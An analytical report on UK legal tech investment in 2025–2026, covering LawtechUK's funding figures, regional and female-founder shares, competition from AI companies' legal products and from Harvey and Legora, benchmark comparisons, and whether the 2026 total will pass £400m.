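LawtechUK's regional figures are hard to reconcile with the 2025 column. Legal Cheek gives London's total for that half as £63m, which leaves about £54m for the rest of the country. Luminance raised about £60m, more than the total outside London. If LawtechUK counted that round in London, only about £3m is left there, too little for Definely's £22m. LawtechUK must have missed one of these rounds or recorded a smaller amount for it.

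If it missed Definely, the average for the other companies in early 2025 rises to £1.5m, close to the 2026 figure. If it missed Luminance, the average rises to £3m, and smaller companies did raise less in 2026. It is less likely to have missed Luminance, because the other companies would then have raised £76m, and Tech.eu found only about £10m of UK investment outside the three big rounds.

The fall in the number of companies is a better reason for concern. LawtechUK attributes it to choosier investors. Law360's *Legal Tech Funding Climbs In 2026 Despite Fewer Deals* (2026) describes a similar pattern in legal tech generally. But Beauhurst counted 22 UK deals in the first three months of 2026, up from an average of about 15 a quarter in 2025.

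Late reporting, especially of small rounds, may explain part of this disagreement, so LawtechUK's count of 17 could rise. Beauhurst's data also has gaps, since its £88.5m total for the quarter is less than the combined amount that Lawhive, Summize and Avvoka announced.

### UK technology as a whole

Young compares the $15.3bn that UK technology companies raised in the first half of 2026 with $8.3bn in the second half of 2025, a rise of 84%. Startups Magazine's *London dominates as UK tech raises $7.8Bn in first half of 2025* (2025) uses data from the same company, Tracxn. Compared with that $7.8bn, the 2026 figure is a rise of 96%, almost the same as legal tech's 95%.

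The match is partly coincidence, because technology funding did not rise everywhere. Investment in UK financial technology fell from £5.0bn to £1.8bn over the same year, although AI-related companies took a larger share of the total, according to KPMG's *UK fintech funding drops to a decade low* (2026). Enthusiasm for AI therefore explains legal tech's growth better than a general increase in technology investment does.

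The number of funding rounds across UK technology fell by 10%, from 543 to 490. Three companies took about a third of the money: the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, the data centre builder Nscale and the self-driving car developer Wayve. This shift towards fewer, larger deals began before 2026. Scottish Enterprise's *Investing in ambition* reports that investment in UK companies of all kinds rose by 4% in 2025 while the number of deals fell by 7%.

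Small companies did better in the wider UK technology market, where seed funding rose by 128% from the second half of 2025, to $1.8bn. Over the same period, the number of legal tech companies raising money outside the largest rounds fell from 19 to 12, and the total they raised fell from £24m to £20m.

### Regional shares

Most of each region's investment in early 2026 came from one or two companies:

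| Region | Share | Amount | Largest known rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 59% | about £134m | Orbital and Lawhive, £44m each |
| Scotland | 23% | about £52m | Wordsmith AI, £52m |
| North-West | 17% | about £39m | Summize, about £37m |
| Rest of the UK | 1% | about £2m | – |

Two Scottish companies, Wordsmith AI and Encompass, raised about £36m between them in 2025, roughly 19% of the UK total. They therefore account for most of the rise in Scotland's share from 2.7% in 2024.

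The East of England's share of UK legal tech investment has fallen sharply since 2024, when companies there raised £55m, or 39% of the total, according to Legal Futures. In early 2026 the region was among those that shared the remaining 1%.

London received 52% of the money in 2024, 53% in the first half of 2025, 37% in the second half and 59% in the first half of 2026. Its share of deals was much steadier in 2025, at 68% in the first half and 70% in the second. When London's share of the money was 53%, LawtechUK concluded that deals outside the capital were "scaling larger than before". Beth Fellner of Legal Geek later called the 2025 results "a nations and regions success story". The number of companies raising money in each region would be better evidence for these claims, because one large round cannot change it much.

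London is still less dominant in legal tech than in UK technology as a whole, where it took 86% of investment. If LawtechUK entered a $60m round as £60m, correcting that would reduce London's legal tech share to 56%.

### Companies with female founders

| | Money raised | Share of all investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £7.6m | 5.4% |
| 2025 | £13.3m | 7.0% |
| First half of 2026 | £3.8m | 1.7% |

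The £3.8m covers six months, so the pace of investment exactly matches that of 2024 and is 43% below that of 2025. The share fell much more sharply than the amount because the big rounds increased the total.

A single round could also explain much of the good result in 2025. AttiFin AI, which is building an AI platform trained on UK law, raised £5m that year, according to LegalTechTalk's *New legal AI startup AttiFin AI secures £5M funding*. If LawtechUK counts AttiFin AI's founder, Shilpa Kaluti, among the female founders, the round makes up 38% of the £13.3m.

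LawtechUK does not explain the fall in 2026 in its published findings, but it notes a "more encouraging long-term trend" in the number of female founders. The share of UK legal tech companies with a female founder rose from 17% in 2024 to 20% at the end of 2025, or from about 46 companies to 63. Companies with a female founder accounted for 17 of the 45 companies the sector gained, a much higher proportion than before.

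Legal Futures reported a larger improvement, from 17% in 2024 to 35% in the second half of 2025, but the two figures cover different groups. The 17% is the share of all companies, and the 35% is the share of companies that raised money (seven out of 20).

LawtechUK has also credited its own programmes. Legal Futures reports that more than 40% of the female-founded companies that raised money in early 2025 had links to one of them. There were about seven such companies, so probably three had links. The programmes may also have picked companies that investors would have backed anyway.

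Six months of data cannot show whether investors treat women unfairly. Each of the five largest rounds in early 2026 was bigger than £3.8m, so none went to a company that LawtechUK counts as female-founded. If a fifth of companies had a female founder and investors ignored founders' gender, all five rounds would still go to companies without a female founder about a third of the time.

The longer record is more worrying. From the start of 2024 to June 2026, companies with female founders made up nearly a fifth of the sector but received 4.4% of the investment. In 2025, about 14 of them raised money, roughly 30% of all the companies that did, but they averaged under £1m each, compared with more than £5m for the rest.

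The total raised by female-founded companies could easily be higher in the second half of 2026. Tech.eu's *Legal AI startup Aavalynx raises £1.5M* (2026) reports an August round for Aavalynx, which was founded by Hanna Roos and makes software that helps companies manage the cost of legal disputes. The £1.5m is about 40% of what all female-founded companies raised in the first half.

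## Competition from Anthropic, Harvey and Legora

On 30 January 2026, three days after Summize announced its investment, the AI company Anthropic released a legal plug-in for its model Claude. Shares in companies that sell information and software to lawyers fell steeply the following week. The launch also affected the UK companies that had just raised money, such as Wordsmith AI. Wordsmith runs partly on Claude, so one of its suppliers was now offering a similar product to the same customers.

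### What the plug-in does

Anthropic published the legal plug-in and ten others for Claude Cowork, according to Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Cowork is an AI agent for people who do not write code. Users give it access to a folder on their computer and set it tasks such as organising files or drafting a report. The legal plug-in adds instructions for reviewing contracts, tracking compliance and sorting non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which are promises to keep information confidential.

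Suppose a company's only lawyer has 30 NDAs from suppliers to review. An ordinary chatbot would need someone to upload the documents and explain what to look for. With the plug-in, Cowork can open the folder containing them, check each agreement against the company's rules and pick out the few that need the lawyer's attention. The company can also rewrite the plug-in's instructions, because Anthropic published them openly.

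Damien Behan, technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the plug-in was "effectively a set of prompts". Law firms already used similar prompts in other tools, and anyone could download Anthropic's and use them with a different model. According to DIGIT, Anthropic said the plug-in did not give legal advice and that lawyers should review its analysis before relying on it.

### The fall in share prices

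Most of the fall in share prices came on Tuesday 3 February. The figures below are from Goodman, DIGIT and Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*.

| Company | Main business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | nearly 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal information and software | 15% to 18% |
| RELX | Owner of LexisNexis | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | 13% |
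| London Stock Exchange Group | Financial data and markets | 13% |
| Sage | Accounting software | 10% |
| Pearson | Education publishing | nearly 8% |
| Experian | Credit reports | 7% |

Reports differ on how far Thomson Reuters shares fell, probably because journalists checked the price at different times of day. The company's legal business brought in roughly half of its $1.46bn revenue in the latest quarter, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Investors worried less about its legal database than about its newer software for automating lawyers' work, which it was relying on for growth.

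Goodman says Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and "related legal technology stocks" lost more than $285bn in market value over five trading days. That total must include much larger software companies. If shares fell by 15% on average, the companies had to be worth $1.9trn beforehand to lose that much.

Michael Kennedy, who runs legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that investors were probably betting against the big publishers' growth, not their survival. Even a small drop in expected growth can lower a company's value noticeably. A simple valuation formula divides yearly cash flow by the return investors require minus the growth they expect. With a required return of 8% and expected growth of 3%, a company is worth 20 times its yearly cash flow. If expected growth drops to 2.1%, it is worth about 17 times, or 15% less.

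On 24 February, shares recovered part of the loss when Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, and LexisNexis said it was adding the plug-in to its own AI platform. Thomson Reuters gained 11% and RELX 5.5%. If their prices had not moved in the three weeks since the fall, Thomson Reuters would still have been about 6% below its price before the fall and RELX about 9%. Goodman wrote afterwards that the market had not recovered.

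The plug-in does not explain the whole decline. Morningstar says fear of AI had weighed on the legal publishers since the summer of 2025, and the analyst Raymond Blyd says their prices peaked before July 2025.

### Four legal products in five months

The plug-in turned out to be a small first step. By October, four of the largest AI companies had released dedicated legal products, which Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, lists:

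| Company | Product | Released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude for Legal | May |
| Google | Gemini Enterprise for Legal | August |
| OpenAI | Astra for Law | September |
| Microsoft | Copilot for Legal | October |

Ambrogi notes that all four companies follow much the same plan. Each offers ready-made legal skills or agents, along with connections to the specialist products that lawyers already use.

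In late October, Anthropic added six tools that legal teams can adapt and share. *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) describes them, and several do work that UK companies sell. One checks contracts against a company's playbook and sends any departures to whoever can approve them, which is close to Wordsmith AI's main product. Another shows the owner, next step and deadline for every open piece of legal work, much like the tracking that Wordsmith AI had promised for September. A third puts chosen terms from a stack of contracts in a table, with links to the exact wording.

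OpenAI's Astra for Law combines the GPT-6 Astra model with settings and tools for legal work. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed it for law firms and companies that make legal software. Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham & Watkins and Ropes & Gray were among the firms working with OpenAI on legal technology, according to Lewallen's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI let every customer of its main business product request access.

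Lawyers already write in Word, so Microsoft does not have to persuade them to open a new program. Copilot can propose a change to a clause, and Word records it as an ordinary tracked edit. One of Microsoft's lawyers said a review that might take an hour could often take several minutes.

However, Microsoft's figures for the early version suggest light use. Over six months, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about 70% of them. That is around 55 edits per user, or two a week, and a single heavily negotiated contract could need 55. Microsoft also reported high scores from its own evaluations but published no results from an independent legal test.

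### The argument that specialists will lose their customers

Goodman quotes Ambrogi's argument that many legal tech companies rent an AI model, build an interface around it and add the steps of a particular legal task. These companies assumed that their model suppliers would stay neutral, but Anthropic now sells all three parts directly to customers. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown* also treats this move from supplier to "workflow owner" as the important change.

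Specialists such as Wordsmith AI and Summize have to justify a second subscription to companies that already pay for Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft made its legal skills available to these customers, so they can try contract review before they speak to a specialist. Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow, wondered in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* whether such tools could become the only ones a legal department needs.

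Customers pay specialists mostly for what they add to the model. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, prices that AI companies normally quote per million tokens (words or pieces of words). A 30-page contract might be 20,000 tokens and a review of it 3,000, so the model would cost about 35 cents per review. Kennedy said the plug-in showed that such software was "not as hard" to build as some legal AI companies "need it to be".

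Competitors can also copy features quickly. In October, the two best-known legal AI start-ups, Harvey and Legora, released the same product under the same name a day apart (LawFuel, *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name*, 2026). If such well-funded companies cannot keep a lead for more than a day, a clever feature is unlikely to protect a smaller company in Manchester or Edinburgh.

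The AI companies' behaviour so far is a good counter-argument. Behan thought Anthropic mainly wanted to show what its model could do, so that others would build legal products on it. Since May, Anthropic has added more than 60 connections to legal products, including Legora. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched with 26 plug-ins from legal tech companies. Microsoft launched with more than two dozen partners.

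These partnerships also carry risks for a specialist. If lawyers reach its software through Claude or Copilot, the AI company controls the screen they use all day and can see which features are worth building itself. Being left out could be worse. Microsoft's list includes Harvey, Legora and the contract software company Juro, but not Orbital, Wordsmith AI or Summize.

### Blacklaws's reply

Christina Blacklaws of LawtechUK responded to the plug-in's launch when the programme published its 2025 figures. Blacklaws said that when a generic AI platform enters the market, demand for tools that make it work safely and reliably "doesn't diminish; it grows". Legal Futures also quotes Blacklaws as saying that investors showed they agreed during 2025 by backing companies with specialist knowledge, structured data and professional oversight.

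The investment figures are weaker evidence than Blacklaws suggests. The plug-in did not exist when investors made their decisions in 2025, and more than half of the £227m raised in the first half of 2026 was probably also agreed before its launch. Orbital and Summize announced rounds worth about £81m together in the week before the launch. Lawhive announced its £44m six days after the launch, so its investors had almost certainly agreed terms before it.

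Wordsmith AI's funding round is the best evidence for Blacklaws's view. The company sells contract software to in-house legal teams, the customers Anthropic was targeting, and it raised £52m four months after the launch. It raised another $14m in August, when Claude for Legal was already on sale.

The three things Blacklaws names give unequal protection:

- **Specialist knowledge** is the easiest to copy when it consists of written instructions. Anthropic gave its first set away, and law firms can write their own. Instructions that lawyers have corrected over thousands of real cases are harder to reproduce.
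- **Structured data** protects whoever owns it. Kennedy thinks Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis still have a real advantage because of their case law and other content. Most start-ups have no comparable collection, though Orbital has licensed access to official American property forms. An owner of data can also sell access through Claude, as Bloomberg Law does.
- **Professional oversight** is necessary, but the customer may already have it. A company with five lawyers can use them to check Claude's work. A person getting divorced has no lawyer to do this, so oversight is worth much more in Lawhive's market than in Wordsmith AI's.

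Lawhive is the least exposed of the big UK companies because it sells finished legal work, so a better or cheaper model reduces its costs. Orbital's maps and property data give it some protection. Wordsmith AI and Summize face the most direct competition because Anthropic's first plug-in included contract review, as does Microsoft's product.

### Specialist tools tested against ChatGPT

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has run the most useful independent comparisons. Its first study, in February 2025, tested Harvey and other specialist tools on tasks including summarising documents, answering questions about them and editing contracts (LawSites, 2025). Harvey came first, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. But the study included no general-purpose product, and the most common request Vals AI received afterwards was to add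 one.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025, compared ChatGPT with three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and with lawyers who were not allowed to use generative AI. American law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, wrote 200 questions on US law with model answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

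Accuracy made up 50% of the mark, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, specialist tools | 78% to 81%, average 80% |
| Accuracy, ChatGPT | 80% |
| Cited sources | Specialist tools 6 points ahead of ChatGPT on average |
| Overall mark, all four AI products | 74% to 78% |
| Overall mark, lawyers | 69% |

The specialists' advantage came from their sources, where they scored six points higher. Sources count for 40% of the overall mark, so this added 2.4 points. The result supports Blacklaws's point about structured data, but the lead is narrow for products that cost extra, and Vals AI warned that it might shrink as AI companies improved their research tools. ChatGPT was more accurate than the specialists, on average, in five of the ten types of question.

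Bad citations matter more than 2.4 points might suggest. Vals AI counted over 370 reported cases in which lawyers or others used AI to prepare court documents that contained invented citations or wrong analysis. Lawyers who have to check every source may well pay for a tool that finds better ones.

The study probably understated what specialist tools can do, because each product received a single question with no follow-up and could not use its built-in workflows. Some of the strongest specialists did not take part. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that at least one major company took part but then refused to let its results be published. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, which tends to remove bad results. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

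The 2026 tests mostly compare AI models with each other. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, two versions of Claude and one of Google's Gemini scored highest as of 1 October, with between 88.3% and 88.6%. In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reported that Astra for Law came first on Harvey's test covering 24 areas of law and had a leading result on Vals AI's newer research test.

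When the best models are this close, a specialist can switch supplier if one raises its prices or becomes a rival. But it also gains no lasting lead from the model it uses, since its competitors and customers can buy the same one. Harvey's documents, for instance, were better formatted and structured after it adopted GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but Legora can build on OpenAI's legal version too.

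General-purpose models are still weak at directing people to local legal help. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on ordinary people's legal problems. The models explained the law better than they referred people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria (EconoTimes, *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, 2026). This is an opening for consumer companies that know which local court, charity or lawyer can help.

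Neither of Vals AI's comparisons with lawyers included the UK companies that raised the most in 2026. A test comparing Orbital or Wordsmith AI with Claude or Copilot on English lease reports or contract reviews would give much better evidence of whether investors in the two UK companies are right.

### Where UK law firms are spending

UK law firms are buying AI. *SME firms focus on profit over turnover amid AI spending* (Rose, 2026) reports that 79% of the 39 firms surveyed by the accountants Crowe, or about 31 firms, had committed specific funds to it. The firms had turnovers between £1.7m and £69m, so the survey leaves out the largest firms, and it gives no amounts.

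At Pinsent Masons, one of those larger firms, profit per equity partner fell by 7.2% while revenue rose by 3% (Lewallen, 2026, *Pinsents PEP drops 7.2% after 'bumper year of investments'*). The firm had spent on technology, senior recruits and new offices abroad, so its AI bill may explain only a little of the fall.

The surveys also do not show how firms divide their spending between specialist and general-purpose tools. Clyde & Co, a London firm, decided to give every colleague a premium Copilot licence after adoption approached 90%, while Clifford Chance and other large firms use Orbital's specialist software for property work. Many firms will probably give everybody one general tool and buy specialist software for work that is frequent or risky enough to justify it.

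Companies seldom announce the customers they lose, so this evidence makes all of them look more successful than they are. Some reported sales may also not last. The investor Zach Abramowitz warned in Law360's *Legal Tech Funding Soars As AI Upstarts Take Over* (2025) that firms often test several products at once without intending to keep them all. The sellers may still record those trials as annual recurring revenue.

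### Harvey and Legora

Harvey, an American company, and Legora, a Swedish one, sell general legal assistants that can research, draft and review documents across many areas of law. Both sell to law firms and in-house teams, so they compete with UK specialists for the same customers. They have also raised much more money than the UK specialists.

| | Harvey | Legora |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $600m in two rounds, at a valuation of $5bn by June | $80m |
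| October 2025 | – | $150m, at a valuation of $1.8bn |
| By March 2026 | $200m, at a valuation of $11bn | Valuation of $5.6bn |

The Daily Upside reported the October round, and YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026) gives the March figures. In February, Goodman reported that Legora was negotiating to raise $400m. The £227m that UK legal tech companies raised in the first half of 2026 is about $303m at the exchange rate Law360 used in October. A $400m round would be about a third larger.

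Legora's valuation roughly tripled over five months that included the plug-in's launch, and Harvey's more than doubled in nine months. Private investors evidently did not share stock market investors' fear. They may have expected fast-growing start-ups to take business from the old publishers, whichever company supplied the models.

Harvey and Legora both depend on businesses that now compete with them. Legora relies mainly on Anthropic's model. Harvey began with OpenAI and added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025, which leaves it less exposed to any one of them. Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, contrasted Anthropic's plug-in with a "production-grade platform" that hundreds of legal teams use together. Anthropic has since narrowed that difference by releasing shared tools with controls to keep teams' confidential work apart.

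Harvey and Legora may be the more immediate danger for UK companies. They already have lawyers' trust and sales staff who understand legal work, and they can afford to add property or contract features at a low price. Their funding doesn't guarantee success, though. Abramowitz pointed out that rivals can now emerge with far less capital, citing NewCode.ai, which had raised no outside funding when DLA Piper's European offices chose it. The investors who put £156m into three UK companies should worry about this too.

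### Worldwide funding

Legal tech companies worldwide raised more than $1bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Law360's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research*. As in the UK, a few companies raised a disproportionate share of the money. Investors preferred software that does legal work over software that researches the law.

The total sounds low beside the $3.56bn that Law360 counted for the first half of 2025, but much of that was not new investment in start-ups:

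| First half of 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All funding | $3.56bn |
| Less debt, mostly Wolters Kluwer's bonds | $1.23bn |
| Less existing shares sold in the workplace software company Deel | $0.30bn |
| **Remainder** | **about $2.03bn** |

That is about $1bn a quarter, so the third quarter of 2026 may have been little better than an average quarter in early 2025. YesPress puts venture funding for all of 2025 at about $6bn, or $1.5bn a quarter. Against that average, the 2026 figure would look even weaker unless it was well above $1bn.

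Law360 counted $214m for the UK in the first half of 2025, roughly a tenth of the $2.03bn. Harvey raised nearly three times the UK figure in the same six months. The AI company Anthropic raised $30bn in February 2026, about 100 times what the UK legal tech sector raised in the first half of that year.

### Investors and law firms

Will Evans of the investment bank Guggenheim Securities, who advises on investment in law firms, said in late November that AI had slowed interest in the firms while investors worked out its effects. He told a London conference that "every investor now looks at a law firm through an AI lens first" (Rose, 2026, *Rise of AI "slowing down" investors' interest in law firms*).

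The main fear is that clients will get most of the benefit from AI. Suppose a job takes ten hours at £300 an hour, and AI halves the time. A firm that bills by the hour earns £1,500 instead of £3,000. A firm that charges a fixed £3,000 doubles its profit if its costs fall from £2,000 to £1,000. Evans said American investors were keen on firms that defend insurance claims, where replacing paralegals with AI could raise margins.

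Another reason for caution, besides AI, was the collapse of the large American firm Weil, which Evans said had made people "pause for breath". Evans's business depends on these deals, so the admission that they have slowed carries some weight.

This hesitation could help some legal tech companies. An investor who wants to profit from cheaper legal work may prefer Lawhive, which sets its own prices and owns the software, to a traditional partnership that would have to change how it charges. The hesitation is less helpful to companies such as Orbital, some of whose customers bill by the hour.

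## Whether 2026 will pass £400m

UK legal tech companies will probably raise less than £400m in 2026. To pass that figure, they would need to raise more than £173m between July and December, but the known UK rounds announced in that period by early December total about £27m.

Hilborne reports that LawtechUK put the market on track to surpass £400m in 2026 if investment in the second half continued at current levels. Law360's summary omitted that condition and called the sector "likely" to pass £400m. Another £227m would bring the year's total to £454m, so investment could fall by about 24% in the second half and the total would still reach £400m.

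LawtechUK also expects fewer companies to receive investment in 2026, so each would have to raise more for the year's total to reach £400m. If 20 companies raise money in the second half, as in 2025, they would need an average of almost £8.7m each, compared with £2.1m in late 2025.

Repeating the first half would also require a new set of very large rounds. Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI raised £156m of the £227m, and companies rarely raise that much twice in a year. Lawhive waited about 14 months between its Series A and its Series B, and Wordsmith AI waited 12. If the other companies matched their £71m from the first half and no company raised a round as large as those three, the 2026 total would be £298m.

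### The slowdown in late 2025

LawtechUK said something similar in October 2025, describing the sector as "on track for strong year-on-year growth if the pace continues", according to Legal Futures. But companies raised only 36% as much in the second half of 2025 as in the first. The year still beat 2024 because the first half had been so strong.

If investment falls by the same proportion in 2026, companies will raise £82m in the second half and £309m in the year. The unexplained £30.2m in LawtechUK's total for 2025 changes that estimate, but not by enough to reach £400m:

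| Where the £30.2m belongs | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Second half as a share of the first | Same pattern in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (LawtechUK counted it twice) | £116.6m | £42m | 36% | £309m |
| First half | £146.8m | £42m | 29% | £292m |
| Second half | £116.6m | £72.2m | 62% | £368m |

The second half of 2026 would have to bring in more than 76% as much as the first.

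This test is weak, though, because 2025 is the only year for which LawtechUK has published both halves. There is no obvious reason for investors to avoid legal tech every autumn, so the 2025 pattern may just reflect when a few companies happened to need money. Luminance's round of about £60m was roughly half of the total for the first half of 2025, assuming LawtechUK counted it. If Luminance had raised that money in July instead, the second half of 2025 would have been stronger, and the same method would give more than £630m for 2026.

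A single round could also bring the 2026 total to £400m. From the £309m estimate, that would take £91m, much larger than the biggest known UK legal tech rounds of the past two years, Luminance's £60m and Wordsmith AI's £52m.

*Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the US company Harvey raised about £412m in September, which alone would have taken the UK total past £400m if Harvey were a UK company. The German company Noxtua raised more than €100m the same month (Tech.eu, *Noxtua raises more than €100M as C.H.BECK takes majority stake German legaltech*, 2026). The publisher C.H. Beck took control of Noxtua in that deal, so LawtechUK would have to decide whether to count a similar UK deal as an investment or an acquisition.

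### Rounds announced since July

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it does | Amount | Included in the £27m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Wordsmith AI | Software for in-house legal teams | $14m (£10.5m) | Yes |
| August | Aavalynx | Software for managing the cost of disputes | £1.5m | Yes |
| October | Slater & Gordon | Law firm | £10m | No, a conventional law firm |
| 16 November | Alecto | Conveyancing firm built around AI | $20m (£15m) | Yes |
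| 18 November | Perry AI | AI for the legal work of private investment funds | $2.2m (£1.6m) | No, may not be UK-founded |
| 24 November | Intelligent Legal Solutions | Software for private investment funds | $11m (£8.2m) | No, may not be UK-founded |

DIGIT (2026) lists Wordsmith AI's round among Scotland's August deals, and *Investors put another £10m into S&G as turnover soars* (Rose, 2026) reports the Slater & Gordon investment. Tech.eu reports the other two excluded rounds in *Perry AI secures $2.2M to automate legal work across private capital* (2026) and *Intelligent Legal Solutions secures $11M Series A to expand ProVision platform* (2026). Perry AI could well belong in the total because it has a British investor, Haatch. Intelligent Legal Solutions looks less likely to belong, since its earlier backers include Chicago Ventures, according to *ILS (Intelligent Legal Solutions) Raises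 $11 Million Series A* (2026). Including all six rounds gives £47m, far short of £173m.

Some UK rounds are certainly missing, most likely from July, September and October. Law360's *Legal Tech Roundup*, for example, leads with fundraising in legal AI and names Xapien, Blee and Flex Legal. Small rounds may also be reported late, and December is not over.

But small rounds cannot fill a gap of £146m. Outside the five biggest rounds, companies raised an average of about £1.7m in the first half of 2026. At that average, 86 more companies would have to raise money to fill the gap, and only 17 raised any between January and June. So the total can reach £400m only if several large rounds have gone unnoticed or are still to come this year. The announced rounds from the first half add up to about £200m, or 88% of LawtechUK's total, so few large rounds go unnoticed.

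The 2026 total looks most likely to fall between £260m and £320m, with perhaps a one in ten chance of passing £400m. Even £260m would be 38% above LawtechUK's total for 2025.

Revisions to the first-half figure could also change how much the second half needs to reach £400m. If LawtechUK finds rounds it missed, the second half needs less than £173m. If it did enter a $60m round as £60m, correcting the mistake would cut the first-half total to about £211m and leave about £189m to raise.

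### Alecto, the largest known round of the second half

Alecto is a London conveyancing firm that uses AI to handle house sales and purchases. Its software reads and checks documents and chases people for replies around the clock, while a human conveyancer makes the important decisions. Chasing replies could matter as much as reading documents, because a purchase can stall for days waiting for one search result or one answer from the seller.

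Will Rice founded the firm in September 2025 after six years building Gen H, a mortgage lender. He bought Gen H's legal company, Generation Home Legal Ltd, for £326,558 and renamed it Alecto Conveyancing, according to Companies House records reported by Rose. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates specialist property lawyers, oversees the firm.

The American investment firm Insight Partners led the £15m round. *AI law firm Alecto raises $20m as it targets UK conveyancing* (Young, 2026) lists the other investors, including Firstminute Capital, FJ Labs, the Rigby Group and the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Simon Rogerson, who runs the Octopus investment group, and John Reynolds, who founded the keyboard app SwiftKey, invested their own money.

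Alecto plans to find customers through mortgage brokers and estate agents. Each buyer moves house only occasionally, but a broker can send new buyers every week, which avoids some of the advertising costs that have put investors off consumer law. Alecto is also on the approved lists of 65 mortgage lenders, including the 30 largest. If it were not on a lender's list, the lender would normally need a different firm to do its side of the work.

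Alecto says its revenue reached a rate of £6m a year within eight months of starting to trade, and that it has handled property deals worth over £1bn. It grew from three staff in January to 85 in November. The revenue and transaction claims are at least consistent with each other. If the homes averaged £300,000, £1bn is about 3,300 transactions. Eight months at the £6m rate would bring in £4m, or about £1,200 a transaction, which is a believable conveyancing fee.

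HM Land Registry's figures are much harder to reconcile with Alecto's claimed revenue of £500,000 a month, which would mean more than 400 cases at £1,200 each. Rose found that Alecto made only 23 applications relating to registered land in October, when ONP Solicitors made 10,396.

Part of the difference has innocent explanations. The buyer's conveyancer normally applies to register the new owner, so a firm acting for the seller usually makes no application. Purchases also take months, and a firm that is growing quickly will have many more open cases than finished ones. For both sets of figures to be right, most of Alecto's £1bn must be sales, or purchases that had not yet reached registration. Many of those purchases should have gone through by spring 2027, when the registry's figures will be a much better test of the claim.

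Alecto aims to become the UK's leading provider of property legal services in 2027. It would have needed about 450 times as many applications in October to match ONP. It also plans to open in another country in 2027 and move into other areas of consumer law, so the £15m has to fund all three goals.

### Whether LawtechUK will count a law firm

LawtechUK will probably count Alecto, since it already counts Lawhive, which has a similar structure and owns law firms. Rice's company, Alecto Legal, owns the regulated conveyancing business, and a principal at Insight Partners has joined Alecto Legal's board. This suggests that the investors bought shares in the parent company rather than the law firm. The government's recent list of lawtech companies that improve access to justice also included a regulated business, as Rose reported in December.

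The published rules could also support the opposite decision. LawtechUK (2023) excludes consultancies because of their type of business, and a strict reader could exclude any law firm for the same reason, since clients pay Alecto for legal work rather than for its software.

Slater & Gordon, a long-established law firm, is an easier case. Its £10m of new equity came after revenue rose by 51% in a year. If LawtechUK included every law firm that uses AI and raises money, the total would soon measure investment in law firms. A sensible test is whether a firm built its business around its own technology, as Alecto says it did.

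The decision affects only £15m, less than 9% of the money the sector needs in the second half, so it is very unlikely to determine whether 2026 passes £400m. It has a larger effect on the known total, which falls from £27m to £12m without Alecto.

### Acquisitions

LawtechUK has good reason to exclude acquisitions from its total. The money paid in an acquisition normally goes to the company's previous owners, not to the business, so counting it would make a year when many founders sold their companies look like a year of new investment.

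Three deals since the start of July therefore add nothing to the £27m:

- The investment group Blackfinch bought Lawdable and Wenup, according to International Adviser's *Blackfinch Group acquires Lawdable and Wenup to bolster planning support*. Wenup handles prenuptial and cohabitation agreements, and Lawdable will help financial advisers refer clients for wills, trusts and similar work.
- In October, Opus 2, which makes software for commercial disputes, bought Bundledocs (Legal Futures' *Opus 2 acquires Bundledocs to advance its position as the leader* (2026)).
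- In November, the law firm Founders Law bought Tilder, a contract review service. Rose (2026), in *Startup-focused law firm acquires AI platform to boost services*, reports that Tilder's AI does about 80% of the work under a lawyer's supervision.

Szaniszlo reports four acquisitions in the second half of 2025, so the pace looks similar. The Tilder deal also shows how the distinction between law firms and legal tech is changing. Founders Law plans to build its own operating system over the next 18 months and sell some routine legal work as products. If it then raises money from investors, LawtechUK will face the same question it faced with Alecto.

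### The next Snapshot

LawtechUK is likely to publish its next Investment Snapshot around the end of February 2027. *UK Lawtech Investment Hits Record £189M Amid AI Surge* (Sareen, 2026) reports that LawtechUK released its figures for the second half of 2025 on 26 February 2026. Both of its first-half Snapshots came out in October.

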